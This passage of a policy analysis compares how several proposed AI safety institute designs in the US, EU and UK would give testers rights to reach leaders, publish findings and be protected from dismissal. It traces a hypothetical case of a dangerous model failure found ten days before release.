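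A power to block releases would turn the institute into a regulator, and companies might then share less with it voluntarily. Supporters can answer that voluntary access is already unreliable, citing a September report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Parliament could also pass a much smaller law that didn't affect the institute's relations with companies. This law could give the institute a duty to publish and report to Parliament, like that of the Office for Budget Responsibility, and a right to write to the prime minister. The institute might lose some of the informality that has helped it since it moved to the Cabinet Office, but a later prime minister would have to ask Parliament before closing this channel.

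### How the designs compare

The table lists scores for the designs that are specific enough to judge. It omits the rights to a vote, to a standing invitation and to have superiors pass on the testers' disagreement, because none of these designs includes them.

| Right | Federation memo | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend without an invitation | Emergency meetings the director calls | AI policy processes; level unclear | AI policy processes; level unclear | No |
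| Adviser to the leader by law | Yes | No | Partly; advising the president is a duty | No |
| Put items on the agenda | Yes, in an emergency | No | No | No |
| Independent channel | Yes, to the president and NSC | Yes, to the NSC | Yes, to the NSC | Only to the AI Office |
| Publish without clearance | No | Partly; NIST review and developer consent | Partly; summaries of audits | Partly; the secretariat applies exceptions |
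| Receive a reply | No | No | No | Partly |
| Protection from dismissal | No | No | No | Partly; two-year terms |

Moving the center to another department would not by itself change any of these entries. A British law could change all of them or none, depending on what Parliament wrote. The American AI Security Act gives the NSA power over developers but no new right to be heard by the president.

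The three American designs in the table all provide a channel to the White House, but none protects the person who uses it from dismissal or requires a reply. This may be deliberate, because protection from dismissal has faced greater legal risk since *Trump v. Slaughter*. A duty to reply faces less legal risk, and Congress could add one to the AI Security and Innovation Act in a sentence.

### A failure found ten days before release

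Suppose that ten days before a developer plans to release a new model, testers discover that it can break into hospital computer systems and that its safeguards fail in a third of attempts. The outcome depends heavily on which institute design is in force.

| Design | Who learns of it | Who may stop the message | Who must answer | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation memo | The national security adviser and probably the president | Nobody by law | Nobody | Nothing before the release |
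| AI Security and Innovation Act | NSC staff and the White House science office | The national security adviser, before it reaches the president | Nobody | A report, if the director publishes one in time |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA and the developer | Senior officials at the NSA | The developer, by carrying out the recommendations | Probably nothing |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office, if the panel agrees | A majority of the panel, by not supporting it | The AI Office, by deciding what to do | Possibly nothing |

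Under the Federation's design, the director could call the national security adviser on the first day and hold a Deputies Committee meeting on the second. The officials could prepare export controls or ask the developer to wait, so this design is the quickest way to get a decision from the government. It also puts the director at the most risk, because a commerce secretary who wanted the release to go ahead could not lawfully stop the call but might dismiss the director afterward.

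The AI Security and Innovation Act would also let the director send a letter on the first day. If the national security adviser was busy with a war, the adviser might not get to the letter until after the release. The director could best guard against that by publishing a short version without the details that would help attackers. The developer might object that the report disclosed information it had supplied in confidence, and ten days is not long to settle such a dispute. If the director won, hospitals would at least have some warning.

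Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, the release date depends on the review. If the NSA found the failure on day 20 of its 30 days and obtained the full extension, it would have 40 more days to work on it. The developer would generally have to fix the failure before releasing the model. But if the agency missed the final deadline, the developer could release the model without fixing the weakness. The president might never hear about the case, and would not need to if the repair worked.

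The EU's alert would probably come too late. Suppose a member of the panel learned of the failure from a university team and persuaded 30 colleagues to support a complete alert by the third day. The AI Office's two weeks would end on day 17, a week after the release. The Office could move faster, or open its own investigation as soon as the panel member called, and it could still order changes once the model was on sale. But if the developer had released the weights publicly, nobody could recall the copies.

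In Britain, a law that merely established UK AISI would not change how the institute's warnings reach the prime minister. Its director would still tell the AI minister or Patrick Vallance, the chair of the AI Taskforce, and one of them would decide how urgently to interrupt the prime minister.
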